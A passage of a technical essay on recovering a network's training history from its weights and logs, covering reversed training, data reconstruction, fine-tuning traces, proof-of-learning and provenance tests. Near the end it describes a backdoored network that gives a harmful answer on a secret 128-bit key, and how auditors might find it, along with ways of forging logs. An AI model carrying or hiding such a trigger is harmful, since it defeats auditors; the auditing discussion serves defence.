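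The claim about interpretation is right in one special case, where interpreting w fully means finding a nearly shortest description that regenerates w exactly and running that description to confirm it. By definition, the run takes at least as many steps as the depth of w. But the depth could be much less than the training time, and Jukić grants that training is probably not the minimal program.

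But an interpreter already has w and usually wants to know what the network does. Someone who suspects that the modular network adds modulo 97 can test this on all 9,409 questions with about 3 × 10^10 operations, roughly 15,000 times fewer than the training took. This count leaves out the work of thinking of the hypothesis and finding out how the weights carry out the addition. Depth gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on that work. The slowly computed table was deep but came with its program attached, and the 1,000 pseudorandom blocks were shallow although nobody could find their seeds.

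Jukić also cites a status report according to which a DeepMind team used 20 petabytes of storage and as much computation as the training of GPT-3 to analyse the Gemma 2 models. The team trained sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that split a model's internal signals into parts that are easier to interpret. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, around a third of the estimate for Olmo 3 32B, which is slightly larger than the biggest Gemma 2 model. This popular method needs so much storage and computation because of the number of signals it has to process, and it would need about as much for a network of the same size with shallow weights.

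## What has been recovered from trained weights without logs

Finding out what a network does can take far less computation than training it did, but how it came to have its weights is a separate problem. Researchers have tried to recover several parts of that history from finished networks, including the training data, its subject and the order in which the network saw it. Some of what they failed to find may be lost, and some may only be hidden in the weights.

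### Running the training backward

Training takes a network through a long sequence of weights, so one might try to start from the last and undo the steps one at a time. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, worked out how to do this for gradient descent with momentum. In this method each step follows the velocity v, a running average of recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient g alone:

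v′ = γv − (1 − γ)g

w′ = w + αv′

Here α is the learning rate, and γ, a number below 1, is the fraction of the old velocity that carries over. To undo the step, one subtracts αv′ from w′ to get w, computes g again at w, and solves the first equation for v. In exact arithmetic, repeating this recovers the starting weights. But it requires the final velocity, the learning rates and the data used in every step, which make up most of a log.

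Computers round, and rounding can send different weights to the same value. Suppose a network has a single whole-number weight w, its loss is w²/2, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step of plain gradient descent then multiplies w by 0.9 and rounds the result. The 100 values from 0 to 99 land on at most 90 results, so some of them must end up the same. Each step discards about log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. In gradient descent with momentum, multiplying the velocity by the decay factor γ loses information in the same way. Reversing the training means dividing by 0.9 at each step, which enlarges a rounding error about 38,000-fold over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues report that reversed training ends far from the initial weights and usually overflows.

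They saved the discarded bits by storing velocities as integers and keeping the remainder of each division. With γ = 0.9, the packed remainders take about 0.15 bits per parameter per step. For a million parameters and 10,000 steps, that is 190 megabytes, against 40 gigabytes for saving every weight at 32 bits. With γ = 0.98, they take about a thousandth of the space needed to save every weight. They ran the training in reverse only to calculate how the final error depends on settings such as the learning rate at each step. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, computed the same derivatives without needing reversible steps, and one of their two procedures runs forward alongside the training.

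K(h|x) can be small even when rounding discards bits during training. Suppose the network that adds modulo 97 was trained on one processor in a fixed order from a 32-bit seed. Someone with the weights, the code and the data could rerun the training from each of the 2^32 seeds until the final weights matched, and would then have every intermediate step. At 5 × 10^14 operations per run, the search would take up to 2 × 10^24 operations, about twice the estimate for training Olmo 3 32B.

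The seed would be lost if many seeds led to the same weights. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that an ideal optimiser would reach the same optimum from every starting point. In the example with w²/2, the gap between two runs shrinks by 10% per step. If the weights are 24-bit numbers, the gap is at most a few units in the last place after about 160 steps. In practice, networks with several layers end with different weights when they are trained from different seeds.

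### Data that would have had the same effect

Most attempts to recover training data concern fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an already trained network, called the base model, on a smaller dataset. If the developer publishes both versions, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. The counting argument about Olmo's corpus, which is far larger than the weights, does not apply here. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens. At 3 bits per token, the texts contain about 2 million bits, which would easily fit in the 5.7 billion bits of the model's 355 million 16-bit parameters.

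The gradient of a training example shows which way that example would push the weights. SELECT, a method from Morris and colleagues, searches a corpus for a set of examples whose gradients add up to the direction from the base model to the fine-tuned one. It labels the texts with the fine-tuned model and replaces the missing checkpoints with weights interpolated between the two models. It computes gradients for only the last layer to make searching millions of documents feasible.

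In one test the fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four topics. SELECT picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the true data, and a model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy. Random passages gave 66%, and the true data gave 88%. With 14 categories, the selected passages gave 60%, random passages 40% and the true data 88%. Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on web documents and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 2.30 after training on the selected texts, 3.31 on random texts and 2.01 on the true ones.

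But the selected web texts were hardly more like the true ones than random texts were. Their distance from the true texts, computed from numerical summaries of each text's meaning, was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for a random choice. SELECT found data with a similar effect, which is a much weaker result than finding the true data. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it did no better than choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity (2.61 against 2.63), a method that requires no gradients.

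In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to recover only the proportions in which a developer had mixed several kinds of data. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2-small on 5,000 texts at a time, using 40 different mixtures of the categories in each of four datasets. They then took 2,500 labelled texts from the same source and measured how well each category's gradients matched the direction of fine-tuning at 15 points between the original and fine-tuned weights. They used a small network, trained on other mixtures, to estimate the proportions from these measurements.

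The estimates for BERT were off by 4.6 percentage points per category on average, and those for GPT-2 by 10.4. Guessing equal shares gives an error of 15.4 points. For the dataset with ten categories, the GPT-2 estimates were barely better than equal shares (6.4 points against 6.9). Real checkpoints from the training run gave larger errors than the interpolated weights, 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training paths.

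The computation is modest enough that all the experiments ran on an RTX A6000 graphics card, but it is substantial compared with the fine-tuning under study. Computing 2,500 gradients at each of 15 points takes 37,500 gradient calculations, while the fine-tuning took about 45,000. The network that produces the estimates also had to be trained on 32 other fine-tuned models, each of which took as much training as the model under study.

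### The subject of the fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as repeating false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations (the internal signals a model computes as it processes text). When they added a scaled-up version of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, its replies to ordinary requests resembled the fine-tuning data.

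Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 these results and five questions to ask the models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, but with 50 questions, it did so for 39%. In one case the training data consisted only of number sequences, which had given the model a preference for cats. The activations pointed to cats, so the method recovered the effect of the training rather than the appearance of the data.

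Fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no trace. Mixing ordinary web text into the narrow data also weakened the trace. Once there was as much ordinary text as narrow data, GPT-5's average score was no higher than 2 out of 5 for every model. The mixing made one of the three models noticeably worse at learning the false facts but had much less effect on the other two, which still contained information that the method could no longer find.

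Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, got more out of 20 of the same models with less access. They used only the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its predecessor gave to each possible next token. Starting from an empty text or a single word such as "The", they generated 50 passages per model, choosing tokens according to the score

2 log p(fine-tuned) − log p(predecessor)

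which favours whatever fine-tuning made more likely. (They excluded tokens that the fine-tuned model considered very unlikely.) A language model then summarised the passages, and they had the summary graded against the false facts. In 16 of the 20 cases, the summary contained at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the training documents. The activation method averaged 2.4 out of 5 on the same scale, where 2 is the most that a summary can score for naming only the subject. It also took 2,906 seconds per model on an H100 graphics card, and the new method took 17. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models in a similar way, but on ordinary web text, and ranks the tokens whose scores have changed most.

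The generated passages kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator or an expert on Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and she appears in 25% to 56% of the documents on four of the five subjects. The method had therefore recovered an unintended trace of how the data were made. However, her frequency in the passages doesn't reliably match her frequency in the documents. On baking, she appears in 49% of the passages but 0.5% of the documents.

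### What a failed attempt shows

The later method shows that these models kept the details of their training, although the activation results had revealed only its subject.

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B 36 times on 18 public datasets, using LoRA, a technique that stores the change to the weights in a small separate file. A classifier then predicted whether each model's training data were medical texts, code, mathematics, non-English text or creative writing. It was tested only on models whose datasets had not been used to train any of the models it learned from. Chance accuracy is 20%. The classifier scored 64% from text that the models generated, 61% from their activations and 42% from the weight changes. Allowing for the small number of datasets, the interval around the 42% figure runs from 19% to 64%, so that result could be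 chance.

Rane had predicted the opposite order, which was reasonable because anyone with the base model and the adapter can generate the text. The weights must therefore contain at least as much information about the subject as the text does. But the classifier used only 48 summary statistics, mostly about the sizes of the weight changes, which left out their directions.

A failed attempt to recover information therefore doesn't show whether the information is lost or still in the weights but hard to extract. Showing that it is lost takes a counting argument, like the one about Olmo's corpus, or two different histories that end in the same weights. More computation or a better method might settle the question, but may not, since cryptographic theory allows a network to have properties that no efficient test on its weights can find.

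Recovering one property of the training history also reveals little about the rest. Naming one of five subjects gives at most 2.3 bits about the training data, while the 1.5 million tokens in each of Rane's runs would take perhaps 4.5 million bits to describe. Each property needs its own test, because the same 48 statistics that predicted the subject badly identified the exact dataset every time, provided that the classifier had seen another model trained on it.

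### The order in which the data arrived

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't rely on earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Then they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell the first group from the last. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even for strings it hadn't been trained on.

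The classifier detects something more like recency than a date. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an early group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it in the same direction, so heavy exposure can look like recent exposure. After 30 more passes with all six groups mixed, accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was linear, so a nonlinear one might have found more.

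The classifier needs examples whose position in training is already known, so it still depends on a partial log. Krasheninnikov and colleagues noticed a possible way around this, because the direction that separates the fifth group from the sixth also put the earlier groups in the right order. Someone without any records might therefore fine-tune a published model on two new datasets, find the direction that separates them, and use it to order older training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test this on data from before the fine-tuning.

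### Reading the final weights alone

Much less has been recovered so far without an earlier version of the model to compare with. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, printed the weights of small networks as text and asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, what the networks had learned to do. For four networks of about 14,000 weights each, Kundu told Claude that the network played an Atari game and described its inputs and outputs. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. The experiment's 30 calls, including controls, cost $5.93.

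The inputs were the 128 bytes of the console's memory. For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to published maps of what each byte means in each game. It had no matching map for Ms. Pac-Man and failed all five times. So Claude learned from the weights which bytes mattered, and got the rest from its training data.

In another experiment, Kundu removed the outer layers of three language models, trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English respectively, and asked Claude to identify each model's training language. Claude answered English in all 15 attempts, so it was right only in the five attempts on the model trained on English. In the same attempts, it always found the part of the network that copies repeated sequences, without running the network. Kundu reports that an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues got the language right in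 six of six attempts with GPT-6 Astra, though on different networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may guess the dataset correctly from its knowledge of public datasets, so a correct guess is not in itself evidence that it understood the weights.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of data reconstruction, describes a theoretical result for some simple networks that sort inputs into two classes, use a common type of neuron and learn by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under certain assumptions, the final weights of such a network are a weighted sum of its derivatives at the training examples. Researchers have recovered recognisable training data by searching for a set of examples that satisfies this equation.

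*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) finds that the search depends on prior knowledge of the data. Searches that start farther from the true examples end with reconstructions farther from them. The attack also gets harder as the network approaches a solution of the equation, though one might expect it to get easier. If many different datasets satisfy the equation, the equation alone cannot identify the true one, however long the search runs.

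### What each method was given

Nearly every method above relied on an earlier version of the model or on data of a known kind, and either one is a partial log.

| Study | Recovered | Earlier version of the model | Data or labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Data with a similar effect | Yes, plus details of the optimiser | A large corpus to choose from |
| Huang and colleagues | Proportions of the mixture | Yes | Labelled samples from the same source |
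| Minder and colleagues | Subject | Yes | None |
| Brzozowski and colleagues | Subject and exact details | Its output probabilities | None |
| Rane | Subject | Yes, for the weight changes | Other fine-tuned models with known data |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Order of the data | No | Examples with a known position |
| Kundu | Atari game | No | None, but a description of inputs and outputs |

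*The Reference Matters* (2026) predicts attributes of the training data from published weights, but only coarse attributes, and only within a known family of related models.

Membership inference requires the most prior information, because it estimates whether a particular record was in the training data and the investigator must already have that record. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), in an idealised model of training the best possible attack uses only the network's loss on the record, compared with the loss of networks trained without it. For membership inference, access to the weights would then be no better than being able to measure the loss. Some authors add that a positive result shows only that the record was probably used in training, not that the model stores it.

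## How training logs shorten the work of recovering history

Developers often keep much fuller training records than the partial logs used in most of the recoveries described so far. How much these records help depends on whether someone wants to regenerate the weights, check a claim about the training, or answer a question about one stage of it.

### Depth given a log

*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (Qiu, Wang and Xu, 2026) defines the conditional depth of a string x given a log y, at significance b, as the shortest running time among programs that print x when given y as input and are at most b bits longer than K(x|y).

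One might expect a useful log to lower this depth, but it can raise it. At a significance of 200 bits, the million-bit string made from only the final state of the 28-hour hash chain is 4,000 hash applications deep, because storing that state takes only 108 bits more than storing the seed and the loop. If the log contains the seed, the program that runs the chain needs only the 20-bit loop instruction. A program that stores the final state still needs 256 bits, so the difference grows to 236 bits, and at the same significance the string is 10^12 applications deep. Nobody is worse off for having the seed, but the fast program no longer counts as nearly minimal. (This is also why the weights of Olmo 3 may be deep given the corpus although they are probably shallow on their own.)

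The number of bits of help an investigator needs, K^t(h|x, y), is a better guide to a log's usefulness. A program doesn't have to use the log, so K^t(h|x, y) never exceeds K^t(h|x) by more than a constant.

*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) shows that the depth of a pair is the larger of the depth of one member and the depth of the other given that member. For a training log and its weights, that is the larger of the log's depth and the weights' depth given the log. This holds on the Busy Beaver scale, which counts 10^24 steps as at most about 80 bits and so can't distinguish a training run from a file copy. At ordinary running times, the pair is at most about as deep as this rule implies, because making the log and then the weights takes at most twice as long as the slower stage. Proving that the pair is at least about that deep would seem to need a chain rule that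 holds under time limits.

### Sizes and costs of four logs

The table is for a hypothetical training run the size of Olmo 3 32B's, with 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens of text and 10^24 operations, divided into a million steps of 10^18 operations each. In this example, everyone has the text, and repeating the arithmetic gives exactly the same results. Each log also contains everything in the rows above it.

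| Log | Size | Operations to regenerate the final weights | Operations to check the whole history | Operations to reconstruct the network at step 600,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and seed | 12 megabytes | 10^24 | 10^24, in sequence | 6 × 10^23 |
| Order of the data | 21 gigabytes | 10^24 | 10^24, in sequence | 6 × 10^23 |
| Checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 384 terabytes | Copying only | 10^24, in 1,000 independent parts | 5 × 10^20 |
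| State after every step | 384 petabytes | Copying only | 10^24, in a million independent parts | Copying only |

The code is assumed to take 10^8 bits, the generous estimate used earlier. If the seed determines how the software shuffles the documents, recording their order takes no extra space. If it doesn't, and the corpus consists of 5.5 billion documents of 1,000 tokens, recording their order takes about 1.7 × 10^11 bits, or 21 gigabytes. In that case, nobody could repeat the run from the code and the seed without this record.

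A checkpoint is larger than the published weights because it also stores what training needs to continue, which for common optimisers includes two running averages for each parameter. At 32 bits per number, a checkpoint takes 384 gigabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for the published weights.

Recording the order of the data saves no computation on any of the tasks in the table, but it lets someone look up other facts immediately, such as which texts the network was trained on in step 600,500. Checkpoints help most with finding when something changed. For example, if the network never lost the ability to solve a certain problem once it had gained it, testing about ten checkpoints, halving the remaining interval each time, narrows the first success down to a range of 1,000 steps. Rerunning those steps to narrow it further takes another 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the whole training.

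### Checking a chain in parallel

The million-bit string sampled from the hash chain is its own log, because it contains 4,000 states taken at equal intervals. To check it, 4,000 machines can each start from one stored block (or from the seed, for the first block), apply the hash 2.5 × 10^8 times, and compare the result with the next block. They finish in about 25 seconds, although producing the string took 28 hours. Together they still apply the hash 10^12 times, as many as it took to produce the string.

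A checker with fewer machines could test a random sample of the segments, but a sample can miss the breaks in a forged chain. Suppose a forger uses two machines, one that runs the chain from the seed and one that starts from an invented state in the middle. She finishes in 14 hours, and only one of the 4,000 segments is false. A checker who tests 100 random segments has a 2.5% chance of finding it. With ten machines, the forger finishes in under three hours and leaves nine false segments, and the checker has about a 20% chance of finding at least one.

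Checkpoints divide a training run in the same way. If 1,000 groups of machines each start from a different checkpoint and rerun the 1,000 steps to the next, together they can check the whole run in a thousandth of the time it took.

### Storing intermediate results or deriving them again

Qiu and colleagues study the choice between storing and recomputing for systems that answer questions by logical inference from a finite list of stored premises. A stored premise has derivation depth 0. Any other statement has a derivation depth one greater than that of the deepest statement from which it follows in a single step. If we think of each training step as an inference and each checkpoint as a premise, the derivation depth of a network's state is the number of steps since the last checkpoint.

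Qiu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, derivation depth equals conditional logical depth up to a constant factor. Let q be a statement with derivation depth d, and let m be the number of premises. Writing out a derivation takes on the order of d log(m + d) bits, because each step has to point to the earlier statements it uses. The theorem sets the significance level to a constant multiple of this length, which is large enough to allow a program that stores the whole derivation and replays it. That program runs for about d steps, so the depth of q given the premises is at most about d. For the lower bound, they assume that there are no shortcuts, meaning that if any program prints q in T steps, then q has a derivation of at most a constant times T steps.

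The no-shortcut assumption can hold only for statements that are roughly as long as their derivations, because a print program for q takes about as many steps as q has bits. The final state of the hash chain has 256 bits and takes 10^12 steps to derive, so it violates the assumption by a factor of billions. An example in the paper that does fit joins n + 1 stored facts with "and" in n steps. The theorem therefore leaves out long computations with short results, which are the usual examples of logical depth. Qiu and colleagues say that derivation depth does not generally coincide with execution time.

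Their rule for when to store a result doesn't depend on this theorem. Let ρ be the number of derivation steps treated as equivalent to storing one bit. If a result takes ℓ bits to store and d steps to derive, and f people ask for it, deriving it each time takes fd steps. Storing it takes the equivalent of ρℓ steps, plus d steps to derive it once. Ignoring lookups, storing the result takes fewer steps in total when f exceeds 1 + ρℓ/d. For typical statements that have no short description, ℓ is about d log(m + d), so the break-even number of requests is on the order of ρ log(m + d) and hardly depends on the length of the derivation.

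A checkpoint's size doesn't depend on how much computation went into it, so the ratio ℓ/d can be very small. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, and storing a gigabyte costs 2 cents a month. Recomputing 1,000 steps then takes about 700 chip-hours and costs $1,400, while storing a 384-gigabyte checkpoint for a year costs $92. The checkpoint is worth keeping if the chance that someone will need it within the year is more than about 1 in 15.

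The same prices determine how far apart the checkpoints should be. Let s be the cost of storing one checkpoint, c the cost of one training step, T the number of steps and k the number of steps between checkpoints. Storage costs sT/k. A question about a random step requires rerunning k/2 steps on average, so f questions cost fck/2. The total is smallest when

k = √(2sT/(fc))

This gives a checkpoint about every 1,150 steps with 100 questions a year, and about every 11,500 steps with one question a year.

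### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned a log of this kind into a protocol that a developer can use to show that she trained a model. They intended it for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking the work of untrusted computers that take part in a training run.

The developer records the weights every k steps, which examples she used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. She encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp so that no one else can copy it and claim to have published it first. If training runs for E epochs of S steps, the log contains ES/k copies of the weights.

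The verifier measures how much the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. In each epoch she picks the Q largest changes and reruns the k steps that led to each. She accepts the log if every rerun ends within a distance δ of the recorded weights. Over E epochs of S steps each, the reruns take on the order of E × Q × k training steps, or a share Qk/S of the original training. For example, with 10,000 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every 100 steps and five reruns per epoch, she repeats 5% of the training.

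The verifier needs to see a larger share of the data. A given data point appears in at least one rerun with probability 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E. In the example, that is 40% after 10 epochs and more than 99.99% after 200, so a developer with a private dataset may have to show the verifier nearly all of it.

Jia and colleagues argue that working backward from the final weights to a valid log takes at least as much computation as training. But a thief could avoid that work by training a stolen model for a few more steps, logging only those, and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues therefore require the starting weights either to come with their own earlier proof or to pass a statistical test. The test checks whether the values in each layer follow the distribution the developer says she drew them from, but not how they are arranged within the layer, so anyone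 could choose the arrangement and still pass. Requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a published 32-bit seed would be stricter, because it would leave only 2^32 possible sets of starting weights.

The tolerance δ is another weak point. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formally defines a log as valid if each recorded state is within a fixed distance of what the training rule produces from the state before it. Each check starts from a recorded state, so the allowed errors can add up. Over 1,000 segments, a log can drift by up to 1,000 times the tolerance and still pass every check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable.

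### Exact repetition and short proofs

The tolerance is needed only because of rounding noise, which developers can remove by fixing the order of additions. They can also calculate at higher precision and then round the results. Two machines will then disagree only about the few values close to a rounding boundary, and the log can record which way the original run rounded them.

If training repeats bit for bit, the log can contain a 256-bit hash of each state instead of the state itself. For a million steps, that takes 32 megabytes instead of 384 petabytes. Two people who have run the recipe and disagree about the final weights can then find the first step on which they differ in about 20 comparisons. They compare their hashes for the middle step, then for the middle of the half that must contain the first disagreement, and so on. A judge needs to rerun only the step they find, which takes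 10^18 operations. The judge can get the state before it from either person and check it against the hash on which they agree. This works as long as one of the two is honest, but someone must have repeated the whole training.

Checking the result of a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Most of the work in training consists of matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a fast test for it in the 1970s. The test checks whether AB equals C by comparing A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random vector of 0s and 1s. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication of A and B takes 10^12 multiplications, while the test takes 3 × 10^8. A wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/2, so 40 rounds reduce the chance of accepting it to less than one in 10^12 and still take about 80 times fewer multiplications. The test requires exact arithmetic, because rounding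 can make the two sides differ slightly even when C was computed properly. It also requires the claimed product C, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

A developer can also run the training and produce a succinct proof, which is a short cryptographic proof that a given program, applied to data with a given hash, results in weights with a given hash. Anyone can check the proof in a tiny fraction of the time the training took, without seeing the data if the proof system is designed for that. But producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. Systems that handle arbitrary programs typically multiply the work by thousands or more, which puts a run of 10^24 operations far out of reach. Specialised systems for matrix multiplication do better, but they handle the ordinary rounded arithmetic of training poorly. Jia and colleagues chose to rerun steps because the cryptographic methods available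 in 2021 had been designed for using a trained model and would have required changes to the training algorithm.

These methods show that the recipe produces the weights, but none of them can prove that the weights are deep, because they would give the same result if a shortcut existed.

### A faint trace of the training order

The order of the data in a training log doesn't save any computation, but Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that a developer can use it to test whether someone else's model derives from hers. The test works because language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones.

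The developer runs her training examples through the suspect model, records the probability it assigns to each, and calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in her training run. Because she shuffled the examples at random, the correlation should be close to zero if the suspect model is unrelated to hers, even if it was trained on the same texts in a different order. The random shuffle also lets her calculate the exact probability of a false alarm without any assumptions about the data.

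The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so a single example provides almost no evidence. But the random error of a correlation over n examples is about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million examples. A correlation of 0.01 is ten times that error and would occur by chance about once in 10^23 tries. Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtracted the probabilities that an unrelated model gave to the same texts, because some texts are easier to predict than others. This reduced the number of examples needed to about a tenth.

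The tests covered more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about 10^(−8). Four of the six exceptions were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest Pythia size tested. Three of these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid their origin had also damaged them.

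The trace also survives further training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after one pass through its data. The order of the first pass was still detectable at a significance level below 10^(−10), though this took 64 million query tokens, compared with 5 million for the fine-tuned OLMo models.

The test is much harder if the developer has only text that the suspect model wrote. One method counts how often eight-token phrases from the text occur in each part of the training data. Even for text from the developer's own unmodified model, it gave a median p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) of 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Another method repeats the last part of the training with the data in a different order and checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained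 copies do. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it reached a median p-value of about 0.001 with only 640 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues could use existing copies that had been trained on different shuffles of the last 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the run, but a developer without such copies would have to make them. In tests with much smaller models, the method stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

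This method lets a developer confirm a recorded order but not reconstruct a lost one. A correlation of 0.01 amounts to roughly 0.00007 bits per example, or about 70 bits for a million examples, while writing down their order takes about 18 million bits. The weights may contain more information about the order than these probabilities do, but nobody has shown how to extract it.

The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the developer reports the order of the training examples honestly. If she could see the suspect model first, she could rearrange her record so that the examples to which it assigns higher probability come later, and produce any correlation she likes. Publishing a hash of the order before the suspect model appeared would rule this out.

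### Predicting behaviour that the weights already fix

A network's weights determine its answer to every possible prompt, apart from any random choices made while it runs. Measured by K, a training log therefore adds no information about the network's future answers beyond the weights. The log can still be very useful, because some of what the weights determine may be hard to work out from them.

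Suppose someone trained a network to give a particular harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a certain random 128-bit key, and to behave normally otherwise. The weights determine which key works, but if there is no way to read it from them, an auditor would have to try up to 2^128 keys. If she has the training data and the key occurs in one of its 5.5 billion documents, she can find it by running the network on all of them and watching for the harmful answer. For a model of Olmo 3's size, this takes about a third as many operations as the training did. Someone who knows which document contains the key can identify that document to her in about 33 bits, instead of the 128 bits needed to specify the key without the data.

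To find out how a network responds to one known prompt, such as a request for the capital of France, an auditor can run the network, and the log doesn't help. A log is useful for finding prompts worth testing. It can also mislead, because training data doesn't always change a network's behavior. The auditor still has to run the network on the suspicious prompt, but this is quick.

### What stops a false log

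Training logs can contain mistakes. The documentation of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which researchers often use to study training, states that duplicates had been removed from its training data. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their test, the model's probabilities instead matched the order of the data with duplicates (a p-value of 10^(−60)). Because they had records of both orders, they could find the error without retraining anything.

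A log that regenerates the weights exactly is hard to fake if it is short enough. Suppose the corpus is public and fixed, and the log consists of the code and the order of the documents, which take about 1.7 × 10^11 bits. The published weights of Olmo 3 32B take 5.1 × 10^11 bits. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 2^(3.3 × 10^11) strings as long as the weights can come from any such log, so a match would not be a coincidence. The weights still take about 3.5 × 10^11 bits after lossless compression, so a forger could not hide a copy of them in the order of the documents.

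This protection disappears if the forger can also choose the data. A corpus with 1.6 × 10^13 bits of information could hold the weights about 30 times over. The forger could write a program that appears to train on the corpus but reads the weights out of it. Anyone inspecting the code would notice a crude version but might miss a subtle one. The data hashes and timestamps of Jia and colleagues help, because a developer who published a hash of the data before the weights existed can't have built the data around the weights.

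By the slow growth law, if the weights are deep given the corpus, a fast process that starts from a shallow state has only a small probability of producing the pair. A forger who has only the weights therefore can't quickly make such a corpus to match them from simple materials. This holds even if the weights and the corpus are each shallow, as in Bennett's XOR example.

In practice, the law is of little use to a verifier. She can't measure the depth of a log, and a log full of invented checkpoints may look just as complicated as a real one. To tell them apart, she has to rerun some of the segments, which tests the history directly and doesn't require the law.

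A deep log also doesn't show who did the work, because a stolen copy is just as deep. Only the signature and the timestamp connect the log to a particular developer.

The law is even less useful for detecting small lies. A developer might train 1,000 models with different seeds, publish the best, and claim it was the only one. The log would still regenerate the weights, and the seed she chose contains at most about 10 bits of information about the choice. Changing a date or a dataset name in an otherwise true log alters a few dozen bits, so the log's depth stays the same up to a similarly small change in significance, whichever version is correct.
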